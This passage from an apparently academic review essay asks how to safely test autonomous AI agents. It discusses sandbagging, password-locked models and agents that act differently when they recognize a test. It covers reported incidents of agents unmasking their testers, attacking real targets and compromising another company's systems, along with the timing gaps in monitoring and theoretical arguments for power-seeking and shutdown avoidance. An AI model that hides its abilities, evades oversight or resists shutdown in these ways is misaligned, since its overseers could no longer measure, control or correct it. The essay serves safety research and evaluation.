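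The elicitation results also do not show that a system should choose its own goals. In the tests by McFadyen's team, Kapoor's team and AISI, people set the task and the agent chose only how to do it. Much of the extra capability came from more tokens and more attempts, which evaluators can supply inside a sandbox. Anthropic's test of whether its agents could build a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run, cost about $20,000 and ran in a sandbox. The measurement version of the argument therefore justifies long, well-equipped tests more readily than open access to the world.

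Evaluators can sometimes learn more about what an agent can do by giving it less autonomy. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that people step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a puzzle that a website uses to keep out bots. An evaluator who refused to help would record a failure and learn nothing about how the agent would handle the rest of the task. Human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent did by itself, but it better shows the most the agent could achieve.

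A failure is harder to interpret, because the evaluators may have written a poor prompt or the system may have held back. Bengio and colleagues report that models have performed worse in experimental evaluations than in other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging. To study hidden abilities under controlled conditions, other researchers trained "password-locked" models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that if the imitation is perfect, no test of the unchanged model's behaviour without the password can expose the hidden ability. Further training on a few good examples often brings the ability out, because training changes the model.

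More freedom to act would not solve this problem. A password-locked model would keep imitating the weaker one in the open world until someone gave it the password, whereas an evaluator who could retrain it might recover the ability in a laboratory. Researchers built these models to hide their abilities, so the models show that concealment is possible but not how common it is.

A capable agent might also hold back only when it recognizes a test. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) warns that agents may behave harmlessly under test and then pursue their objectives in the real world. A realistic trial might be harder to recognize, but an agent with more access can collect more clues that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an agent that identified one of its human operators and the organization testing it from inside a sandbox, although AISI had taken measures to prevent this.

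Developers can also make some safety decisions without first knowing what a system can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a threshold it calls Critical. Read strictly, the rule applies only after somebody has measured the capability. But in August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on a model called Astra because early tests could not rule out that it had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached it.

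Davidson and colleagues had proposed a general form of this precaution, a "safety buffer" that triggers protective measures at a capability level below the one known to be dangerous. A developer with a buffer needs only a cautious estimate of what a model could do, not a demonstration. The drawback is that some harmless models will be restricted unnecessarily.

### The circular dependence

A trial of a system that is free to act is safe only if the safeguards are stronger than the capability the trial is meant to measure. To choose strong enough safeguards, evaluators need to know roughly how capable the system is, but if they knew that, they would have much less need for the trial. Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) argued similarly in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* that nobody could safely let early agents act on their own in the world until there was a safe way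 to test them there.

The problem is most serious for the most dangerous abilities, because testing them thoroughly may require the dangerous activity itself. Bengio and colleagues give the example of tasks involved in developing weapons. A realistic test of hacking includes the tools a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access for this reason, which weakened the test's containment, and that it paused its riskiest tests after some agents used the access against real targets.

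An invented example shows how the circle affects a decision. Suppose a developer wants to give an agent a week of open access to a network, and estimates the expected cost of the trial as

expected cost = p × L × f

where p is the chance that the agent tries something dangerous, L is the loss if it succeeds, and f is the chance that containment fails. Let p be 2% and L $10 million. If the developer assumes that containment fails 1% of the time however capable the agent is, the expected cost is 0.02 × $10 million × 0.01, or $2,000. If the developer values the information from the trial at $10,000, the trial looks worthwhile.

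But a more capable agent is more likely to get past the safeguards. The developer should therefore replace f with an average of the failure chances at each level of capability the agent might have, weighted by how likely each level is. The table does this for two invented guesses about the agent.

| Agent's capability | Chance that containment fails | Likelihood, optimistic guess | Likelihood, cautious guess |
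|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1% | 70% | 55% |
| Moderate | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Strong | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| **Average chance of failure** | | **2.8%** | **10.3%** |
| **Expected cost of the trial** | | **$5,640** | **$20,610** |

The trial is still worth running if the chance that the agent is strong is 5%, the optimistic guess, but at 20%, the cautious guess, its expected harm is twice its expected benefit. Nearly all of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the agent is strong. The developer therefore needs to know which guess is closer before deciding whether to run the trial, but was hoping to learn this from the trial itself.

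The example may also understate the trial's cost, because a stronger agent could do more damage as well as escape more easily. If a strong agent could cause a loss of $100 million, the expected cost under the optimistic guess would rise from $5,640 to $50,640. The method also assumes that losses are recoverable. A developer who runs many trials can offset one expensive failure with the value of the others, but nobody could do that after a permanent loss of human control.

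### Breaking the circle

The usual reply is to raise autonomy in stages. Evaluators start with a system that has little access and strong containment, then use what they learn to decide whether the next step is safe. In the invented example, the developer could first run the agent on a sealed network where even a strong agent has only a 2% chance of getting out. On the cautious guess, this trial has an expected cost of $1,410. If the results cut the likelihood of a strong agent from 20% to 2%, and raise the likelihood of a weak one by the same amount, the original open trial would have an expected cost of $2,646. The combined expected cost of both trials would then be less than half of what the information is worth.

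OpenAI took a broadly similar approach after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents in a hacking test compromised another company's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training. The company then delayed its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. A leading developer can evidently stage its work in this way, though OpenAI said that doing so brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

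Whether staging works depends on how well the results of one stage predict the next, and the elicitation evidence is mixed. AISI found that success across a whole set of hacking tasks rose steadily as the token budget grew, because each increase brought a few more tasks within reach. That pattern favours small steps, but a single ability can appear abruptly. An evaluator who stopped at 20 million tokens would have seen no model finish the simulated company network, while a budget of 30 million might have changed the result. AISI treats it as an open question whether runs with small budgets can predict runs with large ones. It also found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones did, so a small trial may miss more as models improve. Staging would not work at all if a model held back in the early stages.

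Evaluators can also test the steps of a dangerous act separately. To take over computers outside its test environment, an agent might have to escape its sandbox, find a weakness in another machine and copy itself there. AISI has built separate benchmarks for sandbox escape and self-replication, so evaluators can look for these abilities without giving an agent the means to carry out the whole sequence. If an agent reliably fails at a necessary step, even after evaluators have tried hard to elicit the ability, that is good evidence that it cannot complete the sequence. Success at every step is harder to interpret, because an agent may still fail to combine them, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* warns that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another.

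Evaluators can also keep a trial reversible, so that people can stop it and undo its effects. They can give an agent copies of files, play money and accounts with low limits, and use a second program to monitor it. Naihin and colleagues built a monitor of this kind, which stops a test when an action crosses a safety boundary and ranks suspicious actions for people to examine. OpenAI's monitoring in August 2026 aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep acting for about an hour, so a trial under these rules would be reversible only if people could undo everything the agent might do in that time.

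Restoring a deleted file is easy, but nobody can take back an email that an agent has sent or a stolen password it has posted online. Kapoor and colleagues could have withdrawn their app from the App Store, but Apple had already received the invented telephone number. Gradual deployment is even harder to reverse, because withdrawing a system that people rely on causes its own disruption. Bengio and colleagues note that this makes problems difficult to fix after release.

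## The theoretical case against: unpredictability and the pursuit of power

Raising an agent's autonomy in stages works only if its behaviour at one stage is a reasonable guide to its behaviour at the next. Critics of greater freedom have two theoretical reasons to doubt this. First, a system that never stops producing new things will eventually produce something its evaluators did not foresee. Second, an agent with almost any goal may benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, even if it behaved well when it could do neither.

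### Approval that runs out

By definition, an open-ended system always goes on to produce something harder to predict for an observer who has stopped studying it. In *Position*, a paper at this year's International Conference on Machine Learning, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) conclude that if an inspector approves such a system once and then stops studying it, the approval may not cover what the system produces later.

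They write h(A) for the harm that an artifact A causes, and M_t for what the observer knows after studying everything the system has produced up to time t. The estimated risk of an artifact is the harm the observer expects on average:

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

An artifact is acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no higher than a threshold ε. Certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t* for which

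R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

In words, an artifact due soon passes on the observer's present knowledge, but one due later does not.

Suppose a laboratory runs a system that invents one cleaning chemical a day. A dangerous chemical would cost the laboratory $500,000, and the laboratory accepts an expected harm of up to $1,000 per chemical. On day 10, its inspectors, who have studied every chemical so far, estimate the danger of later ones.

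| Chemical | Chance that it is dangerous, as estimated on day 10 | Expected harm | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 11 | 0.1% | $500 | Yes |
| Day 30 | 0.2% | $1,000 | Just |
| Day 100 | 2% | $10,000 | No |

If the laboratory certifies the whole system because the next chemical looks safe, it also allows a chemical with ten times the risk it meant to accept. Sheth and colleagues give a parallel condition for alignment, using a measure of distance from human values instead of harm.

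A fixed goal normally makes a system easier to predict. Anyone could predict that AlphaZero would try to win, even though few people could predict its next move. Sheth and colleagues point out that an ordinary reinforcement learning system at least favours behaviour that earns a high reward, whereas an open-ended system has no stable objective from which to predict its behaviour.

### How far the certification argument reaches

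The definition of open-endedness contains no measure of harm, so it does not guarantee that certification will fail. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their alignment condition does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. A system that composed melodies could surprise its listeners forever without hurting anyone. The laboratory's risk rises in the example only because its inspectors think unfamiliar chemicals are more likely to be dangerous. That assumption is sensible for chemicals, but a critic has to defend it separately for each kind of system.

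Limits on a system's affordances can also block the argument. If nothing the system produces can cause more harm than ε, its expected harm cannot exceed ε, however strange its behaviour becomes. An agent that can affect the world only by spending from an account with $500 in it can't lose more than $500. But it is hard to be sure that the limit covers every route to harm. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a system whose scientific discoveries include one that helps people create a dangerous biological agent. Such a system needs no tools or money to cause a disaster, because a reader can carry out the harmful step.

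The strongest reply is that an open-ended system must, by definition, also be learnable, so an observer who keeps studying it gets better at predicting what comes next. Suppose the inspectors stay until day 99 and can then tell which of two families chemical 100 belongs to. There is a 95% chance that it belongs to a harmless family and a 5% chance that it belongs to one in which 40% of chemicals are dangerous. The overall chance of danger is still the original 2%, which is 5% of 40%. But the inspectors can now approve the chemical if it belongs to the harmless family and reject it if it belongs to the other, where its expected harm would be $200,000. Learnability is therefore a reason to prefer gradual release with repeated inspection to either a single approval or a complete ban.

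Repeated inspection still has to keep pace with what the system invents. The learnability condition requires predictions to improve with study, but it sets no minimum rate of improvement. If inspectors need a week for each chemical and the system invents seven a week, the backlog grows by six every week. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much each artifact may differ from earlier ones, keeping the search close to behaviour known to be safe, and building automatic overseers that adapt along with the system.

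Sheth and colleagues also describe a three-way trade-off in which nobody can maximize safety, speed and novelty together. They mostly assert this rather than prove it, and a better method of inspection could improve all three at once. But with a fixed number of inspectors, a laboratory has to choose between slowing the system down, narrowing its search and accepting more risk. Sheth and colleagues are mainly concerned about unconstrained deployment where a failure could be severe or irreversible. They accept freer exploration in art and games, even before safety is fully understood.

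### Control and creativity

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) had already asked whether people can control a creative search without ruining it. Lehman co-invented novelty search, so the question came partly from inside the field. The three researchers distinguish the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives that drive the search, and the incentives that the resulting agents develop for themselves.

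In ordinary machine learning, designers usually reward something close to what they want, such as accuracy in an image classifier. In an open-ended search, the incentives are often a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good. The designer is more like the regulator of an economy than the designer of a product, and the agents that emerge may pursue goals that differ from both the designer's objective and the incentives.

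Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with biological evolution, which they analyse as if its purpose had been to create beneficial intelligence. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of the results. People inherited hunger and sexual desire, which promoted reproduction in their ancestors' environment, rather than a single-minded wish to reproduce. In rich countries today, more people die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation, and birth control lets people have sex without reproducing.

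This gap between human desires and reproductive success would be a serious failure if the designer had been aiming for reproduction. But Ecoffet and colleagues also credit it with nearly everything of moral worth, including justice, love and intellectual life, because people could question their inherited desires and pursue other ends. An agent that moves beyond its incentives might do something similarly valuable or cause great harm, and the example of evolution gives its designers no way to predict which.

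Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study whatever they like and share everything they find. The other has a central agency that assigns topics and restricts what scientists tell each other. The free society would probably make more discoveries, but some might be weapons that should have been kept secret. The researchers do not know the best balance between freedom and control.

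Attempts to steer living systems have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control pests damaged the ecology and left the pests alone. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing how predictable artificial searches are by running a search for a fixed time, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random choices. If the copies ended up in similar places, designers could foresee the general kind of outcome even without predicting each step, which would weaken the certification argument. If the copies diverged widely, the argument would be stronger.

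### Why many goals might lead to power

The argument from instrumental goals, unlike the argument from unpredictability, gives a reason to expect some kinds of harm more than others. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, traces it to a 2008 paper in which Steve Omohundro applied ideas from economics to AI. He argued that an efficient goal-directed system would tend to develop four sub-goals whatever its main goal: to become more efficient, protect its goal from change, gain resources and avoid shutdown. For example, a chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to stay on because it cannot win once switched off.

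The philosopher Nick Bostrom later stated the argument as two theses. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a superintelligent agent might care only about making paper clips. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things, such as resources and survival, would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If both are right, people cannot assume that a very capable agent will share their aims, but they can guess some of the means it will use.

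Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this reasoning conflates three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents seek it, and that they seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. A forecast of catastrophe requires the third claim, which does not follow from the other two. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money and influence, but very few seek world domination.

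The usual answer is that an AI system may lack these scruples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines that a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it rejected the plan because the aim was to save lives. This shows that a language model can recognize what is wrong with the plan, so designers may not have to write every human value into a formula. But the model's response is weak evidence of how an agent would act, because a system can describe a rule correctly and still break it. Chin reviews recent experiments that test how models act when given goals that conflict with a planned shutdown.

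### The theorem on a small graph

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. The paper represents an agent's world as a set of states, with actions that move the agent between states and a reward for being in each one. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time.

A shortened version of their example shows how the theorem works. At the start, an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room that contains two places, A and B. In the room it can stay in either place or move between them. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward. The table shows every way to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to being off, being in A and being in B.

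| Reward for being off | Reward at A | Reward at B | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room and stay at A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room and stay at A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room and stay at B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room and stay at B |

Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room that contains two other places, and its goal could rank these three places in any of six orders. The agent does best by avoiding shutdown in four of the six cases, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive, because the best place is more likely to be in the room, which contains two of the three. With 99 places in the room, it does best by avoiding shutdown in 99% of cases.

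Turner and colleagues' full graph adds a second, more limited room, so there are four places where the agent can stay forever. They proved that, for any assignment of rewards, at least half of the assignments obtained by swapping rewards between states make it optimal to avoid shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this minimum to three-quarters, which is consistent with three of the four places not being the off state. It also suggests that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one in a million ways of assigning rewards to states would make it best for the character to die immediately.

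To connect this result with power, Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is the reward for being there, and V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from there on. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it already is, and the fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step.

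Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off receives the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent at A can stay there or move to B and remain there. It can therefore choose the higher of two random rewards, which averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. An action seeks power if it leads to states with more power than the alternative does, as entering the room does here.

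The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. When γ is zero, the agent compares only the reward for being off with the reward at the room's entrance, and random rewards are equally likely to favour either. The two places inside the room affect the agent's choice only if it values later rewards.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns optimal policies, but training seldom produces a system that behaves optimally. Turner and colleagues expected later work to close this gap, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies. A more serious problem is the set of goals that the theorem counts. The table treats the six orders as equally likely, but developers do not choose a system's goals by shuffling rewards at random.

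Thorstad makes this objection with the example of an agent whose highest reward is for being off. Most ways of shuffling its rewards would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the rewards it has, so it switches itself off. Counting the shuffled versions that avoid shutdown would help predict behaviour if a slightly different training run could just as easily have produced one of them, but the theorem itself gives no reason to think so.

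The count also depends on how someone divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has three states in the small graph, and A and B are still in the room, the best of the five states is in Dreamland in 60% of cases. The method that predicted an agent would avoid shutdown now predicts it would go to Dreamland.

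A sophisticated agent would probably see that the places in Dreamland hardly differ and value them alike. Thorstad agrees, but he points out that counting states is then a poor guide to shutdown too. A supporter of the theorem could answer that outside Dreamland, an agent's options differ in ways that would matter to most goals, such as how much money or computing power it has. That is plausible, but it assumes something about what an agent's goals are like, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to need very few such assumptions.

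Even if an agent avoids shutdown, it won't necessarily harm anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but have not proved it. Their definition of power also covers an agent trying to put itself in the best position to help people. The theorem is good evidence that surviving and keeping options open are useful for a wide range of goals, but not that real systems will try to take control from people.

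### What random desires predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that the desires of a superintelligent agent, Sia, are random, and uses decision theory to work out what she would probably do. In a single choice between two options, knowing that she is rational doesn't help predict her choice, because her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. With three or more options, she is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In Gallow's example with three options, her probabilities of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%.

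Larger biases appear when one choice leads to another. Suppose someone offers Sia one of five prizes each day and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first prize only if she prefers it to the other four, so the probability that she waits is four in five. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' result that random goals favour keeping options open.

Gallow disputes the inference that an AI biased towards keeping its options open will also seek survival and power. He imagines a game in which Sia can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to risk her life than to protect it. Gallow also doubts that Sia would keep more options by killing everyone, because other people create many of the decisions an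 agent faces. And even if a bias makes an act more likely than its alternatives, the act may still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

Gallow told critics of a draft that they should direct their objections at his probability distribution over Sia's desires, and he asked anyone who objected to propose a better one. His distribution closely follows Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but a trained system's goals depend on its data and rewards. With a better distribution, power-seeking could turn out to be more or less likely than he found.

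*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a conclusion between Gallow's and Bostrom's. It argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that the claim probably doesn't help much with prediction, because people can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. The claim is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, the argument is weak for an agent confined to a few folders and stronger for one that could take over most of the world's computers. Developers who don't know how capable an agent is therefore can't tell how seriously to take the argument.

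### Whether self-chosen goals make power more attractive

When people set an agent's goal, they can usually rule out most of the goals that Turner and colleagues counted. The shop owner who asks for a repair knows that the agent is working on double charges. If the owner lets the agent choose its own goal, the owner can rule out fewer possibilities. The agent's choice still depends on its training and prompt, so it isn't random, but the owner has less reason to expect an exception to the general tendency.

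An agent that expects to choose new goals may also have its own reason to keep its options open. In the small graph, an agent that already has a goal enters the room in two-thirds of cases. An agent that must decide before its goal is settled can expect an average reward of 1/2 if it switches off and 2/3 if it enters the room, so it should always enter. Money, computing power and continued operation would be useful in the same way to an agent preparing for goals it has not yet chosen. This assumes that the agent already cares how well it will achieve its future goals, and not only its present one.

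Short goals reduce the incentive to acquire resources. Many autotelic agents practise a goal for a limited time and then select another, which leaves little time to benefit from extra resources. In the theorem, the preference for the room disappears when the agent cares only about the next step. Goals that an agent can complete are also safer than goals it can always pursue further, since an agent whose goal is to write a newsletter has no reason to keep working once it is finished. But an agent that is free to choose its goals may not keep choosing small ones. This freedom is most worrying if the agent plans far ahead and cares about goals it will adopt later.

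### Whether a free agent would keep its goal

Omohundro and Bostrom expect an agent to protect its final goal from change. The philosopher Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument. A rational agent judges every action by its current final goal. An agent that aims to make paper clips will expect to make fewer if it adopts a different goal, so it has a reason to refuse the change. No higher goal could justify the change, because the final goal is by definition the highest.

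Gallow's random desires partly support this. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or accept new desires that will make her take the first prize. There are three possible outcomes, and in two of them she keeps her desires. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one she likes best, she keeps her desires in two cases out of three. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue a goal it has.

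In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that a general AI could well revise its final goal. He defines full autonomy as the capacity to decide one's own goal or principle of action, a stronger sense than engineers use. His main objection to the finality argument is that an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world, which changes as it learns.

An agent told to maximize the number of paper clips has to decide what counts as one. Totschnig takes up a question from another philosopher, Steve Petersen, who asks whether a bent piece of wire is still a paper clip if the agent has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. If the agent decided it wasn't, it would have no reason to turn the universe into wire. Technical definitions don't remove the problem, because they depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. People today would have the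 same difficulty with an instruction written in terms of phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off.

Totschnig goes further and argues that a general AI would understand that a goal needs support from some value, so it would drop a goal for which it found none. This step is less convincing, because a system might understand why people think a goal needs justification and still not be disposed to abandon one that lacks it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for such an agent. The point about meaning is easier to defend, since it requires only that the agent learns.

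The computer scientist Dennis (2020) raises another objection to the finality argument in a reply titled *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. An agent can avoid actions that would change its goal only if it can predict which actions those are. No model of the world is perfect, so even an agent that always tried to protect its goal could change it by accident. Also, many AI systems do not maximize anything. Some planning programs look for a state that meets a condition, such as having enough paper clips, and then stop.

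Dennis questions whether full autonomy requires a changeable final goal. An agent with the fixed goal of serving humanity might make paper clips until there were enough and then turn to something else. Most people would probably call its behaviour autonomous. If designers could also build in values that the agent could not alter, it might be both autonomous and friendly, but the designers would first have to specify those values accurately.

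A designer risks making a mistake permanent if an agent preserves its final goal, and losing a good goal if the agent can revise it. Totschnig concludes that the fear of an unstoppable paper-clip maker is unfounded, and so is the hope of a superhuman AI that stays under human control. But an agent that gave up paper clips could adopt another goal that was just as bad for people. Totschnig himself asks how confident anyone can be that such an agent would choose principles that include respect for human beings, and his argument does not settle the question.

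### Systems that explain without acting

Gallow raises, then sets aside, the simpler question of why an intelligent system should have desires at all. Programs already play chess and direct air traffic without wanting anything. Yoshua Bengio and another group of researchers developed a similar idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposed a system called Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities to show its uncertainty. The system would have no goals of its own and would take no actions in the world.

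Scientists could use it to generate hypotheses and then decide which to test. Developers could also use it to estimate how likely an agent's proposed action was to cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. This check would resemble Sheth and colleagues' risk threshold, applied before each action with the latest information. It would still depend on good predictions about unfamiliar actions, but a system that reported its uncertainty accurately could refer the hardest cases to people.

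The older reply to such proposals is that agents will outcompete tools, as the writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so a company that lets its system act can work faster and at lower cost. Branwen also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time. Silver and Sutton's case for learning from experience relies on much the same advantage.

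This reply is about what companies have an incentive to build, which laws or liability for accidents could change. It is also weaker as an objection to using a non-agentic system as a check on agents, since a company could do that and keep its agents. But the check would take time and sometimes block a harmless action, so a company in a close race would still be tempted to weaken it.

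## Experiments on what agents do without a task or against their instructions

The argument about power depends on which goals real systems have, and theory alone isn't enough to identify them. To find evidence, some researchers give an agent no task and record what it does. Others assign it a goal and then introduce an instruction, or a plan to replace the agent, that conflicts with the goal.

### Agents told to do what they want

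*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) describes an agent that keeps running without a task. Whenever the agent finishes a response, the scaffold runs it again with its whole history and a note it wrote to itself. It can save memories and send messages to a human operator, who answers but does not normally start conversations. The prompt calls it an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that has no external task and can do what it wants.

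Szeider ran six leading models of the time, three times each, for ten cycles per run. The 18 runs fell into three patterns.

| Model | Runs spent on projects | Runs spent on experiments about itself | Runs spent on philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

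One o3 agent worked on a search method modelled on ants, which find routes by following chemical trails. It added a repellent trail to mark bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program. It could not run the program, but found four bugs by reading it. A Gemini agent wrongly predicted its first action in its next cycle, then redesigned the experiment to predict only the type of action. The Opus agents wrote about identity and consciousness, which Szeider attributes to their training on human text and not to self-awareness.

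Szeider ran each model only three times and set the models to choose their words with little or no randomness, which makes similar runs more likely. Grok 4 still followed a different pattern each time.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is weak evidence against the idea that any free agent will soon seek resources and survival, since the agents could have asked the operator for more. But they could only write notes and messages, and nobody threatened to replace them.

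In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a much smaller model, with 4 billion weights, read and write files and told it to propose its own task whenever the user gave none. Over several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, and programs that check for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes. These are standard programming exercises, common in the text that models learn from.

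The agent solved its tasks well but was poor at choosing them. If it didn't record a finished task, it proposed the same one again in the next run. It explored its folder only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same files. When users asked for more novel tasks it complied, but it didn't save their advice, so the effect soon wore off. Nachkov and colleagues give no counts, so their results show how such an agent can behave but not how often.

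### Agents left with an office's files

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), the largest of the no-task studies, placed agents in a setting closer to a workplace. It used four folders of realistic records written for the study, covering a city budget, hospital ward planning, a college course catalogue and waterway monitoring. Each folder contained unfinished work that an agent could resolve from the records, such as a review awaiting a decision or a gap in the data. Only the agent changed anything in a folder, so no outside event could explain what it did.

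Ten models completed 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. In three-quarters of the runs, the prompt left the work open, for example with "Do what you want." In the rest, it asked for a short summary of the files. Agents read the records in 96.9% of the open-ended runs, but they produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When the prompt asked for a summary, agents produced something in 86.0% of runs, though they read the records in only half of them.

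The table shows how the 1,800 open-ended runs ended.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Wrote no file and ran out of turns or time | 80.3% |
| Read the records, wrote no file and stopped | 2.7% |
| Wrote only trivial or generic text | 6.3% |
| Wrote something that agreed with the records | 9.3% |
| Wrote something that contradicted the records | 1.4% |

Inaction was not always a failure. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but Kozachek and Srivastava had given it no way to ask for one. In a real office, asking for clarification might have been the best response to such a vague request.

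The agents rarely tried to find out what the environment forbids. Such boundary probing made up 0.7% of all turns, and most of it was reasoning about blocked software. The same models had probed more in an earlier test in an almost empty folder, with 0.87 such turns per open-ended run compared with 0.34 among the records. But these rates depend heavily on the wording of the prompts. When the researchers rephrased the prompts for that folder, one model's rate fell from about three turns per run to almost none.

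Kozachek and Srivastava chose the ten models to cover different sizes, companies and countries on an academic budget. Several are small and none is among the strongest systems of 2026, so their average result is weak evidence of how those systems would behave. Results also varied widely between models. Gemma-3-12B produced nothing in the open-ended runs, while Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of them, though most of the files it wrote were generic.

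A later set of runs offers limited evidence about stronger models. The prompt told agents to look through the files for anything that needed doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced an older Claude model in these runs, worked on at least one piece of unfinished work in 87% of its runs, compared with an average of 3% for the other nine models. It was also the only model to write files that contradicted the records, which it did in 35% of its runs. A more active agent can do more useful work but also leave more errors for staff to find.

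The researchers' university used the results to choose an assistant for advising applicants. It picked Mistral-Small-2603, one of the least productive models, because none of the model's files were generic or contradicted the records.

### Groups of agents with no set goal

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world in which 20 agents, all running on the same model, start on a grid where food is scarce. An agent uses energy at every step and dies when it runs out or reaches the age of 100 steps. It can give energy to a neighbour or take energy from one, produce offspring, and leave notes that others can read and change. The researchers explained this world to the agents but gave them no goal.

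The agents used notes to plan food gathering and set up a network for sharing energy. They also stole from one another. In one run, the agents wrote some notes ordering everyone to report to a command hub, others calling for independence, and a later one threatening destruction for unauthorized cooperation.

The researchers' design encouraged some of this conflict. They included taking energy among the available actions and gave each agent personality traits, including a degree of dominance. They added the traits partly to offset the cooperative habits that models learn in training. Scarcity also acted partly as a goal, because groups that failed to gather food died out. *TerraLingua* is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to competition than of what they would choose to pursue without it.

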